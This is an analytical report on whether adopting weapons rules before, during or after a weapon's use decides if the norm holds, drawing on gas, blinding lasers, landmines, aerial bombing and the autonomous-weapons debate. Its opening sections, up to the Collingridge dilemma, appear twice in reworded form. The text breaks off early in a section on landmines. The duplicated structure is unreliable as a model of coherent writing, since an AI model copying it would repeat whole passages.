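# Does timing decide whether weapons norms take hold?

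## What it means for a weapons norm to take hold, and how to date a weapon

A weapons norm is a shared expectation that a weapon, or a particular use of it, is unacceptable. Some of these norms are written into treaties and others are unwritten. Governments have tried to create them before any army had used the weapon, while it was spreading, and after it had killed people for decades. Diplomats and scholars of war have long disputed whether that timing decides if the norm works. The dispute has become practical again because governments are arguing over limits on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets with no further human action.

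In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in battle. They did so by adding a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that has separate protocols on particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states had also renounced projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had such a shell ready to fire. Yet in April 1915 German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, and armies on both sides used gas on a huge scale until the war ended. Adopting a rule early is therefore not enough to make it hold, though it may still help. Testing whether it helps requires defining both "hold" and "early", which is harder than it looks.

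### Norms, treaties and promises

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and political scientists largely agree on this definition. On the paper's account, norms differ from other rules because they carry a sense of "ought". Actors who break a norm meet disapproval, but those who keep a well-settled one meet no reaction because everybody takes it for granted.

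A government therefore cannot create a norm by announcing it. American officials condemned the theft of trade secrets by state hackers, but Finnemore (2017) observes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that condemning it did not create a norm. One began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. New START, which capped the strategic nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, but the expectation that nobody will fire a nuclear weapon, which states have kept since 1945, has no expiry date. The Atlantic Council's *Woolf in Orbis on the role of nuclear norms* (2026) summarises the analyst Amy Woolf's argument that norms now matter more because the formal systems that reduced the risk of nuclear use have gone. A treaty can also exist without the shared belief.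 Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia's signature on the UN convention against discrimination against women. Customary law lies between treaties and norms. The online course *international norms compliance and enforcement* gives the example of the ban on using chemical and biological weapons, which binds even states that never joined the treaties.

A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, usually voluntary and reversible. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and it could withdraw that promise at any time. A call for a moratorium is weaker still. A UN Special Rapporteur called for one on robotic weapons in 2013, which helped put the subject on the CCW's agenda the following year, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

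Diplomats also call some agreed texts norms. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, including that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure. Finnemore explains that governments like this form partly because political agreements need no ratification by the US Senate and can move faster than treaties. Such a text records what the experts accepted, but only the conduct and reactions of governments can show whether they share the expectation.

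### Three tests

A norm can exist without having taken hold. Finnemore and Sikkink define norms separately from behaviour because they want to ask whether norms change what states do, and if the definition required obedience, the answer would always be yes. They look instead for evidence of a norm in the discussion it prompts. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept explaining why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do unless it recognised a growing norm against them.

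In this report, a weapons norm takes hold when states able to break it mostly do not, other states treat any breach as a violation, and the norm survives the breach.

Three tests of whether a weapons norm has taken hold are adoption, restraint and recovery. Adoption means that states sign the rule, write it into their military manuals and speak of it as binding. This is the easiest test to observe and to pass, since a state with no laser programme gives up nothing by renouncing lasers. Restraint means that states able to break the rule refrain from doing so. It is harder to judge because they may refrain for reasons unrelated to the norm, such as a useless weapon or an enemy who would reply in kind. Recovery concerns what happens after a violation, including whether other governments condemn it, whether the violator denies it, claims an exception or says the rule no longer applies, and whether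 armies return to the earlier practice.

These tests have a basis in Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann's four indicators of a norm's robustness, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, list as acceptance in treaties and discourse, incorporation into institutions, compliance, and third parties' reactions to violations. Acceptance and incorporation together make up adoption. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, use a similar mixture of beliefs, rhetoric and actions. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), reviewing the field in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that different concepts of robustness have often led scholars to competing conclusions.

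The sharpest disagreement is over compliance. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) say they think it is a poor measure of a norm's strength. They examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and found that states had modified or replaced them. They look instead for resilience, a norm's ability to recover or stay viable after states have broken or challenged it. This is a useful corrective to declaring a norm dead because states violated it in one war. But if norms hardly ever die, survival distinguishes few norms from one another, and a rule that governments praised in speeches while their armies ignored it for a generation might still count as resilient. Restraint therefore has to stay on the list of criteria.

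Gas shows how much the answers can differ. By 1914 every major European power had joined the 1899 declaration, although the United States had refused, so the norm had succeeded if judged by adoption. By 1918 restraint had plainly failed. Governments renounced the use of gas again in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and in the Second World War Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks but did not use them on one another's troops. That looks like recovery, though Italy and Japan had meanwhile used gas on opponents who could not retaliate with it.

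In 1915, German officials argued that the declaration did not apply at Ypres because their troops had opened cylinders and fired no projectile. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparison of six contested norms, found that norms tend to weaken when challengers deny the core claim and to stay robust when they dispute only its application. The German argument disputed only the application, so it left the rule standing. But the rule did not protect the men in the trenches, which shows that a norm can survive in principle while failing in practice.

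### Three stages, and several clocks

Neil Renic, a researcher on the regulation of armed conflict, divided the life of a weapon into three stages for a seminar at Oxford University. Regulation can come *ex ante*, before anyone has used the weapon in battle; *in media res*, when the weapon is new and in use, but not widely; or *post facto*, when armies have used it widely for a sustained period. From here on, these stages are called "before use", "early use" and "after wide use".

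The scheme is hard to apply because some writers stretch the earliest stage to include any weapon that armies have not yet used extensively, which can change how a rule is classified. Soldiers in the American Civil War reported exploding bullets in the 1860s, a few years before European states renounced them in 1868. The renunciation therefore came during early use under the strict definition, but in the earliest stage under the looser one.

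A weapon can also be dated from its invention, its testing, its fielding (when a government issues it to its forces) or, if they happen, its stockpiling and first use in combat. These dates can be decades apart. The United States first tested a missile against a satellite in 1959. It declared its moratorium 63 years later, in 2022, when no state had yet shot down an enemy's satellite in war, so whether the moratorium came early or late depends on which date is used. Blinding lasers fit the same pattern on a shorter scale, since manufacturers were advertising two types for sale in early 1995, only months before the ban.

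First combat use is the natural date for humanitarian purposes, because that is when people begin to suffer. It may be the wrong date for politics, because by then the weapon has budgets, trained crews and officers whose plans depend on it. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that the law of war governs how wars begin and how armies fight them, but neglects the peacetime years in which designers build legal interpretations and value judgments into software. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe work on autonomous weapons by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who argue that the routines of developing, testing and deploying a weapon can produce norms of their own without public debate, and that these may contradict more fundamental commitments. If they are right, a rule adopted just before a weapon's first combat use may already be competing with an established practice.

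A weapon's date also depends on how broadly its category is defined. The 1899 conference banned the dropping of explosives from balloons. Austrian forces had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, but the first successful bombing from an aeroplane came in Libya in November 1911. So when the rule was made, "bombing from the air" was either fifty years old or twelve years away. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raises the same difficulty about cars. The automobile of 1908 was a new technology, but it is much less clear that the electric car of 1990 was, because so much about it was already predictable.

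The date at which a weapon's history starts can determine whether restrictions seem to come before or after its use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with older weapons, starts the history of gas with its large-scale use in 1915, goes on to the treaties of 1925 and 1993, and concludes that the treaties followed the use. Starting the same history in 1899 would show that states restricted gas before they used it.

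### The Collingridge dilemma

The reason to expect the stage to matter comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology, and that they seldom have both at once. Early on, when control is possible, they cannot know enough about the harmful consequences to justify controlling the technology. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

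The dilemma therefore has two parts, an information problem and a power problem. Collingridge illustrated both with the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design or use, but nobody could have foreseen lead in petrol or the polluted air of modern cities. By the time these effects were known, change had become hard because so much else had developed around the car. Croy attributes this difficulty to interdependence, since changing one developed technology means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more weight on the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continued use.

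Renic applied the dilemma to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Before a weapon is used, campaigners have no victims to point to, and a rule may not fit if the technology develops in an unexpected direction. Afterwards, the armies that benefit from the weapon will defend it. Renic thought the best moment was in between, when a battle-ready version is imminent.

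Taken literally, the dilemma would make control impossible at any date, which experience refutes. Croy objects that knowledge arrives by degrees, and that most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already fixed, which leaves room to act. The UCLA article adds that a new device may do harm by an old mechanism, which people can understand in advance. I think lasers are a good example, because people understood blindness without having to see lasers used in battle.

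## What it means for a weapons norm to take hold, and how to date a weapon

A weapons norm is a shared expectation that a weapon, or a particular use of it, is unacceptable. Some of these expectations are written into treaties and others are unwritten. Governments have tried to establish them before any army had used a weapon, while it was spreading, and after it had killed people for decades. Diplomats and scholars of war have long disputed whether this timing decides if a norm works. The dispute matters in practice again because governments are arguing over limits on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

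In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in battle. They added the ban as a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, whose members decide by consensus. States also acted early on poison gas. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they renounced projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had such a shell ready to fire. But in April 1915 German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, and armies on both sides used gas on a huge scale until the war ended. Acting early therefore cannot be enough to make a rule hold, though it may help. Testing whether it does requires defining "hold" and "early", which is harder than it looks.

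### Norms, treaties and promises

Political scientists largely agree that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, as *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines it. On this account, norms differ from other rules because they carry a sense of what actors ought to do. Those who break a norm meet disapproval, while those who keep a well-settled one meet no reaction because everybody takes it for granted.

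No government can create a norm by announcing it. American officials condemned cyber espionage for commercial gain, but Finnemore (2017) observes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that this did not create a norm. One began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it. New START, which capped the strategic nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Woolf in Orbis on the role of nuclear norms* (2026) summarises the analyst Amy Woolf's argument that norms now matter more because the formal systems that reduced the risk of nuclear use have gone. The expectation that nobody will use a nuclear weapon, which states have met since 1945, has no expiry date. A state can also sign a treaty without sharing the belief behind it. Finnemore's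 example is Saudi Arabia's signature on the UN convention on discrimination against women. Customary law lies between treaties and norms. The online course *international norms compliance and enforcement* gives the example of the ban on using chemical and biological weapons, which binds even states that never joined the treaties.

A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, usually voluntary and reversible. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and it could withdraw that promise at any time. A call for a moratorium is weaker still. In 2013 a UN Special Rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic weapons, which, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), helped put the subject on the CCW's agenda the following year.

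Diplomats also use the word "norms" for some agreed texts. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, including that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure. Finnemore explains that governments like this form partly because political agreements don't need ratification by the US Senate and can be concluded faster than treaties. But such a text records what the experts accepted, and only the conduct and reactions of governments can show whether they share the expectation.

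### Three tests

A norm can exist without having taken hold. Finnemore and Sikkink define norms separately from behaviour because they want to ask whether norms change what states do, and if the definition required obedience, the answer would always be yes. They look for evidence of a norm in the talk it prompts. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no need to do unless it recognised a growing norm against landmines.

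A weapons norm has taken hold when states that could break it mostly comply, and when other states treat a breach as a violation and the norm survives it. The three things to check are therefore adoption, restraint and recovery.

Adoption means that states sign the rule, write it into their military manuals and speak of it as binding. It is the easiest test to observe and also the easiest to pass, since a state with no laser programme gives up nothing by renouncing lasers. Restraint is harder to interpret. States that could break the rule may refrain for reasons unrelated to the norm, for example because the weapon is useless or an enemy would retaliate in kind. Recovery concerns what happens after a violation. Other governments may condemn it or ignore it. The violator may deny it, claim an exception or declare that the rule no longer holds, and armies may or may not return to their earlier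 practice.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann measure a norm's robustness by four indicators: acceptance in treaties or discourse, incorporation into institutions, compliance, and the reactions of third parties to violations (as listed by Dal Mastio and Panizza in *Norms*, 2026). Simmons and Jo (2019) use a similar mixture of beliefs, rhetoric and actions in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*. Lesch and Zimmermann's (2025) review, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, reports that different concepts of robustness have often led scholars to competing conclusions.

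Scholars disagree most sharply over whether compliance shows a norm's strength. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think it is a poor measure. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that the norms had been modified, replaced or made obsolete. They look instead for resilience, a norm's ability to recover or stay viable after states have broken or challenged it. This approach helps scholars avoid declaring a norm finished after one bad war. But if norms hardly ever die, survival distinguishes few norms from one another, and a rule that governments praised in speeches while their armies ignored it for a generation might still count as resilient. So restraint has to remain one of the criteria for whether a norm has taken hold.

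Whether the norm against gas appears to have taken hold depends on the date and the measure. By 1914 every major European power had joined the 1899 declaration, although the United States had refused, so the norm had succeeded in adoption. By 1918 restraint had plainly failed. Governments renounced the use of gas again in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and in the Second World War Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks but did not use them on one another's troops. That looks like recovery, though Italy and Japan had meanwhile used gas on opponents who could not retaliate with it.

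In 1915, German officials argued that the declaration did not apply at Ypres because their troops had opened cylinders and fired no projectile. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparison of six contested norms, found that norms tend to weaken when challengers deny the core claim and to stay robust when they dispute only its application. The German argument disputed only the application and left the rule standing, which matters for the norm's recovery, though it did not protect soldiers at the time.

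### Three stages, and several clocks

Neil Renic, a researcher on the regulation of armed conflict, divided the life of a weapon into three stages for a seminar at Oxford University. Regulation *ex ante*, or "before use", comes before anyone has used the weapon in battle. Regulation *in media res*, or "early use", comes when the weapon is new and in limited use. Regulation *post facto*, or "after wide use", comes when armies have used the weapon widely for a sustained period.

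The scheme is hard to apply because some writers stretch "before use" to include any weapon that armies have not yet used extensively. Soldiers in the American Civil War reported exploding bullets a few years before European states renounced them in 1868. The strict definition places that rule in early use, while the looser one places it before use.

A weapon can also be dated from its invention, its first test, its fielding (when a government issues it to its forces), or, if they happen, its stockpiling and first use in combat. These dates can be decades apart. The United States first tested a missile against a satellite in 1959. Its 2022 moratorium came 63 years after that test, but before any state had shot down an enemy's satellite in war. Blinding lasers fit the same pattern over a shorter period, since sellers were advertising two types in early 1995, months before the ban.

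First combat use is the natural date for humanitarian purposes, because that is when people begin to suffer. It may be the wrong date for politics, because by the time a weapon is in the field it has budgets, trained crews and officers whose plans depend on it. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law of war covers how wars begin and how armies fight them but neglects the peacetime years in which designers build legal interpretations and value judgments into software. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss go further in work on autonomous weapons that Dal Mastio and Panizza describe. They argue that the routines of developing, testing and deploying a weapon can produce norms without public debate, and that these norms may contradict more fundamental commitments. If they are right, a rule adopted just before a weapon's first combat use may already be competing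 with an established practice.

A weapon's date also depends on how broadly the weapon is defined. The 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons. Austrian forces had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, but the first successful bombing from an aeroplane came in Libya in November 1911. Bombing from the air was therefore fifty years old at the time of the rule if balloons count, and still twelve years away if only aeroplanes do. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) raises the same difficulty about cars. The automobile was a new technology in 1908, but it is much less clear that the electric car was one in 1990, when people could predict much more about it.

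The choice of dates can determine the conclusion. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with older weapons, starts the history of gas with its large-scale use in 1915, then lists the treaties of 1925 and 1993, and concludes that the treaties followed the use. A history starting in 1899 would show that states restricted gas before they used it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The main theoretical reason to expect the stage to matter comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He reasoned that to avoid the harm a technology does, people must both know about the harm and be able to change the technology, and that they can seldom do both at once. Early on, they can control the technology but cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control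 has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The dilemma is therefore partly about information and partly about power. Collingridge illustrated both with the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen lead in petrol or modern air pollution. By the time everyone knew about these problems, the car was hard to change because so much else had developed around it. Croy attributes this difficulty to interdependence, since changing one developed technology means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more weight on the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

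Renic applied the dilemma to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Regulators who act before a weapon is used may write a rule that doesn't fit it, because the technology develops in an unexpected direction. If they wait, the armies that benefit from the weapon may set off an arms race. Renic thought the best time to regulate was just before first use, when a battle-ready version is imminent.

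The dilemma cannot be literally true, because it would make control impossible at every date, and experience shows otherwise. Croy objects that knowledge arrives by degrees, and that there is room to act because many technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already fixed. The UCLA article adds that a new device may do harm by an old mechanism, which people can understand in advance. Lasers are a good example, since people already knew what blindness was. Autonomous weapons fit the argument less well. As Renic points out, nobody has suggested that they wound people differently from weapons with a human operator. The doubt is over how well they tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, which is much harder to know beforehand.

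According to Croy, Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons met this standard because it expired after five years, but that also made it easy to abandon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban.

Dated by combat use, with the other clocks noted where they disagree, the main cases stand as follows.

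| Weapon | Year of rule | Stage at that moment | Form of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | 1868 | Before wide use; early use if the Civil War reports count | Treaty declaration |
| Expanding ("dum-dum") bullets | 1899 | Early use, by British forces in colonial wars | Treaty declaration |
| Bombing from the air | 1899 | Before use from aeroplanes; after the Venice balloons | Treaty declaration with a five-year limit |
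| Bombing from the air | 1977 | After wide use | Treaty (Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions) |
| Poison gas | 1899 | Before use | Treaty declaration on gas projectiles |
| Poison gas | 1925 | After wide use | Treaty on use |
| Poison gas | 1993 | After wide use | Treaty on possession and use |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | Before battlefield use | Treaty on use |
| Biological weapons | 1972 | Early use, by Japan in China; several states had built stocks | Treaty on possession |
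| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Before use; already on offer to buyers | Protocol to the CCW |
| Landmines | 1997 | After wide use | Treaty on possession and use |
| Anti-satellite missile tests | 2022 | Before use in combat; 63 years after the first test | National moratorium |
| Cyber operations | 2015 | Early use for destructive attacks; after wide use for espionage | Non-binding UN norms |

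## The view that rules must come before a weapon is used

Under Collingridge's dilemma, governments must either write a rule before they understand a weapon or wait until armies depend on it. Those who want rules before use accept the risk of writing a bad rule because they think negotiators can correct it later, whereas an army seldom gives up a weapon it relies on.

### How a weapon becomes hard to give up

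Supporters of early rules fear entrenchment, in which each step of adopting a weapon makes it harder to abandon. First, a defence ministry pays for research and then production, and the officials who approved the spending then have a reason to defend it. The army builds the weapon into its doctrine, its official account of how it means to fight. Planners who count on a minefield to slow an invasion can't agree to lift it until they have another way to do that, which was roughly the American position on South Korea. Soldiers train on the weapon, build careers on it and lose the skills it replaced. Manufacturers hire workers and look for customers abroad, which gives politicians a stake as well. Finally, rivals buy the same weapon or something to counter it.

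Rivals' purchases probably matter most. A government can cut its own budget or rewrite its doctrine, but short of war only an agreement will take the weapon away from the other side. Anderson and Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, describe in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* how this pressure could affect even states with scruples. In their example, someone builds and sells an autonomous weapon that takes no account of nearby civilians. The United States and its allies would consider it unlawful and refuse to field it, but they would still have to defend themselves against it, and a fast enough defence might need more autonomy than they had planned to allow.

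In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) urge states to act before autonomous systems become so embedded in military doctrine that no state can risk limiting them. Their evidence, a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, supports this advice only loosely. They find that the most durable inspection regimes arose when adversaries stood to lose everything if cheating went undetected and had no other way of detecting it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position late in the Cold War, decades after both had deployed nuclear weapons. The finding suggests that some moments are much better than others for making rules, but it doesn't show that the best moment comes before a weapon is used.

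Governments can also give up entrenched weapons, even when doing so is difficult. In 1997 many gave up landmines that their armies had used for decades.

### What an early rule is worth if it fails

The fullest defence of acting early is *A matter of time* (2025), by Sarah Percy, who co-wrote the work on why norms rarely die, and Neil Renic, who proposed the three stages. They compare the 1868 declaration on exploding bullets, the efforts from 1899 onwards to regulate bombing from the air, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They chose cases from different periods with very different outcomes, and conclude that an early rule usually has value even when it fails at first.

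Their reason is that diplomats and lawyers make new law out of old law, by citing precedents, borrowing wording and arguing that a new weapon resembles one that states have already condemned. An early rule gives them more to draw on, and Percy and Renic think it exerts a "gravitational pull" on similar technologies that come later. The delegates at The Hague, for example, condemned expanding bullets in 1899 partly because these resembled the exploding bullets condemned in 1868. Percy and Renic would therefore judge a rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by whether later negotiators could build on it.

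Expanding bullets support this claim well, because delegates made the comparison openly. Bombing supports it less well. States waited 78 years after the 1899 declaration for a treaty that properly regulated air attacks on land targets, and in that time air forces destroyed whole cities. Percy and Renic reply that the early rules kept a legal path open, and they can show that governments still felt obliged to justify raids. But the destruction gave the negotiators of 1977 a strong argument, and nobody can say how much they also needed the precedent. The thesis also risks becoming impossible to refute if every failure counts as groundwork for a future success. It is most convincing where later negotiators demonstrably used the earlier text.

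A rule made after wide use can serve as a precedent just as well, but an early rule can start to influence other rules sooner. Percy and Renic don't claim that this influence will be good or lasting, and they cite the recent unravelling of nuclear arms control as a case of law regressing.

### Shock without victims, and support from the fearful

Percy and Renic divide the pressures on a weapons rule into moral arguments about what the weapon does to people (normative factors) and its proven or expected military benefit (instrumental factors). At any time, a rule is easiest to make when the benefits look small and the moral problems look severe. Acting before the weapon is used changes the debate because people can then only predict both.

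The moral case against a weapon is harder to make before anyone has used it. Campaigners usually depend on public outrage at a weapon's effects, and an unused weapon has no victims. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan argued that nobody could prove gas shells inhumane because nobody had yet developed them.

Campaigners therefore have to create the shock themselves, largely by grafting, the political scientist Richard Price's term for tying a new norm to one that people already accept. In 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a pamphlet on blinding weapons whose title paired "gas 1918" with "lasers 1990s?". Readers who knew of the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War could picture an injury that no laser had yet caused in battle. Opponents of blinding lasers also appealed to the existing rule against unnecessary suffering.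 Bengt Anderberg and two co-authors had pointed out in 1992 that governments widely accepted the death penalty, yet no state still blinded people as a punishment.

Grafting needs a believable likeness, and governments can more easily dismiss campaigners who exaggerate it. Grafting matters less when the public has little say. In 1868 the governments only had to persuade one another, so Russia could propose a ban on exploding bullets without first arousing public outcry.

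Self-interested states are usually expected to refuse to restrict a powerful weapon. Morton Royse, writing about air bombardment in 1928, thought that the more effective a weapon is, the less armies generally restrict it. Percy and Renic add that high expectations of a weapon can also lead states to support a ban, if they fear losing an advantage they already have. Britain refused to join the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, but by 1907 it worried that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy and wanted the ban extended. The British had misjudged the technology, since aircraft could have strengthened their naval defences, but their mistake gave supporters of a ban a powerful ally. Percy and Renic conclude that ignorance about a weapon's future, normally an obstacle to early rules, sometimes helps to bring them about.

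However, one fearful power couldn't save the ban against the opposition of France, Germany and Italy. To work, a rule also needs the support of states that expect to gain from the weapon, and fear doesn't bring them in. Uncertainty about the weapon may even make them more determined to refuse. Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, argued in 1996 that planners will not give up a project while they cannot fully assess its potential.

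### The viability window

Renic's earlier claim was narrower. On the ICRC's blog in 2019, he advised regulating a weapon just before its first use, based on what he called the viability window. Before the window opens, states dismiss the danger. For almost a decade they rejected proposals for a rule on laser weapons as science fiction, and they became much more receptive when sellers began to advertise the weapons. While the window is open, no army depends on the weapon yet, but governments can foresee a rush to acquire it, and campaigners can turn that fear into support for a rule. Renic thought that a rule on autonomous weapons made at this point would stigmatise them even if the United States and Russia stayed out.

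The two arguments are compatible if the window is when a rule is likely to pass and the later work with Percy explains why failed attempts before then aren't wasted. But the evidence for the window is thin. It comes mainly from lasers, which Renic himself called an imperfect analogy for autonomous weapons. He also conceded that military benefits might overwhelm any attempt at control, however well timed.

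Unlike a laser weapon, which is a recognisable product with a date of sale, autonomy develops through many small changes to software, sensors and the operator's role. Anderson and Waxman doubt there will be a clear break between weapons under human control and weapons without it. In 2013 they cited anti-missile systems such as Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome, which could already select and engage targets after a human operator switched them on. With weapons like these, campaigners may not recognise the time to set rules until it has passed.

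### Preventive arms control

The idea of regulating weapons before they are used predates the debate over autonomous weapons. Kumst's *The Case for Preventive Arms Control* traces preventive arms control to work in the late 1990s by the German parliament's technology assessment office and several peace research institutes. Cold War treaties such as START had mostly limited the number of weapons. The German researchers wanted to examine what laboratories were about to make possible, before military demand and sunk costs narrowed the options. Kumst proposes that technically advanced states set up boards of scientists to monitor civil and military research for this purpose.

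*Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (Altmann 2026) sets out a four-step procedure. Scientists first use physics to work out what a weapon could do to its target. They then ask how armies would probably use it, including in unusual ways. Next they check it against a list of dangers, such as whether it would break the law of war, undermine existing treaties, destabilise a crisis or spread easily. If they find any danger on the list, they draft possible limits and ways for parties to verify one another's compliance. The procedure addresses the information half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it relies on forecasts from physics and military practice instead of evidence from victims. It does less about the power half, because no authority stands above states to impose the result. Military secrecy also hides much of what the scientists need to know.

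The record of preventive arms control is mixed. Altmann finds preventive elements in treaties on nuclear testing, outer space, biological weapons and blinding lasers, among others. His standard is looser than "before use", since a treaty may forbid the further development of weapons that states already possess. He also describes scientists' warnings that only partly succeeded. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained publicly that defences against ballistic missiles would not protect the United States or the Soviet Union and would lead both to build more missiles. Such arguments contributed to the 1972 treaty that strictly limited missile defences. But the two governments went ahead with missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target, although another scientist, Herbert York, had warned that this technology and missile defence were inseparable.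 Overall, Altmann concludes that these treaties did not significantly slow the race to build better weapons.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons inherited the preventive idea. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC now favours a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restrict the types of target and the place, duration and scale of use for all others. In August 2026 the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed to states to negotiate such rules. They wrote that future generations would ask whether leaders acted while they could still set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". In November the ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference had failed to agree a clear mandate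 for those negotiations.

These appeals have shifted from calling for action before autonomous weapons are used to calling for action before they spread, an argument that belongs to the stage of early use. Kumst thought in 2017 that the weapons were close to the end of their development, and Brazil's delegate told the CCW in 2019 of a "narrow historical window of opportunity". By August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the joint appeal described a race towards autonomy that was "already well underway".

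### The case against binding rules now

Anderson and Waxman think that an early treaty is likely to be a bad one. If its drafters describe the technology precisely, new designs will soon make the text obsolete, and if they write more generally, the treaty may be too vague to be worth signing. The states most likely to build the weapons would be the least likely to join. They also warn that a ban could lead to more deaths. A machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, so in some settings it might eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do, but nobody will find out if a treaty forbids the research. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots* they call it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows its benefits. Anderson (2017) also asked why states felt such urgency over weapons that were still "merely hypothetical" when they showed little appetite for a treaty on cyber weapons, which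 already existed and were spreading.

The last point is weaker now that armies have fielded crude autonomous drones, including in Ukraine. The objection about drafting remains strong. Yet Anderson and Waxman reject simple waiting, which they call "shortsighted and faulty". They want governments to act before designs and legal opinions become hard to change, through national reviews of new weapons, open discussion of standards and the gradual growth of common practice. They therefore accept much of the entrenchment argument and disagree with the campaigners mainly over whether the early rule should be a treaty.

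Percy and Renic answer the drafting objection by arguing that a treaty need not succeed at the first attempt, because states make law in rounds and can later widen a narrow rule or replace an outdated one. Drafters can also make a rule less likely to become outdated by requiring a degree of human control, whatever the technology. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, some policymakers value even non-binding declarations as a foundation for later law, which is close to what Anderson and Waxman recommend.

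This reply is hard to reconcile with the fear of entrenchment. If armies grow more attached to a weapon every year, each round of negotiation should be harder than the one before, as it was for the balloon ban in 1907. Percy and Renic's reply therefore depends on that attachment weakening between rounds. They suggest this could happen if the weapon shocks the public once armies use it, if moral attitudes shift, or if the weapon proves less useful than its buyers hoped. They concede that the campaign for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons appears to have foundered, but they still expect its work on definitions and on "meaningful human control" to matter if one of those changes brings governments back to negotiations.

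## The view that norms follow visible harm, and the landmine ban as its best case

Percy and Renic expect that a public shock could bring governments back to negotiations on autonomous weapons. People who think norms follow visible harm believe governments seldom negotiate seriously without such a shock. Ministers have more urgent dangers to deal with, and a weapon that has hurt nobody gives them little reason to renounce something their generals may want. Once armies have used it, surgeons can testify about the wounds and farmers can point to the fields they no longer dare to plough. Combat also shows how useful the weapon is, so a government that gives it up knows roughly what it is losing. Supporters of this view think evidence and outrage can overcome an army's wish to keep the weapon.

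Much of the record supports the view that norms follow visible harm. Project Ploughshares, in *Regulating new tools of warfare*, finds that states have banned most weapons only after war had shown the harm they cause, and treats the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a major exception. Governments banned landmines and cluster munitions after armies had used both around the world, and they renewed the rule against gas after the First World War.

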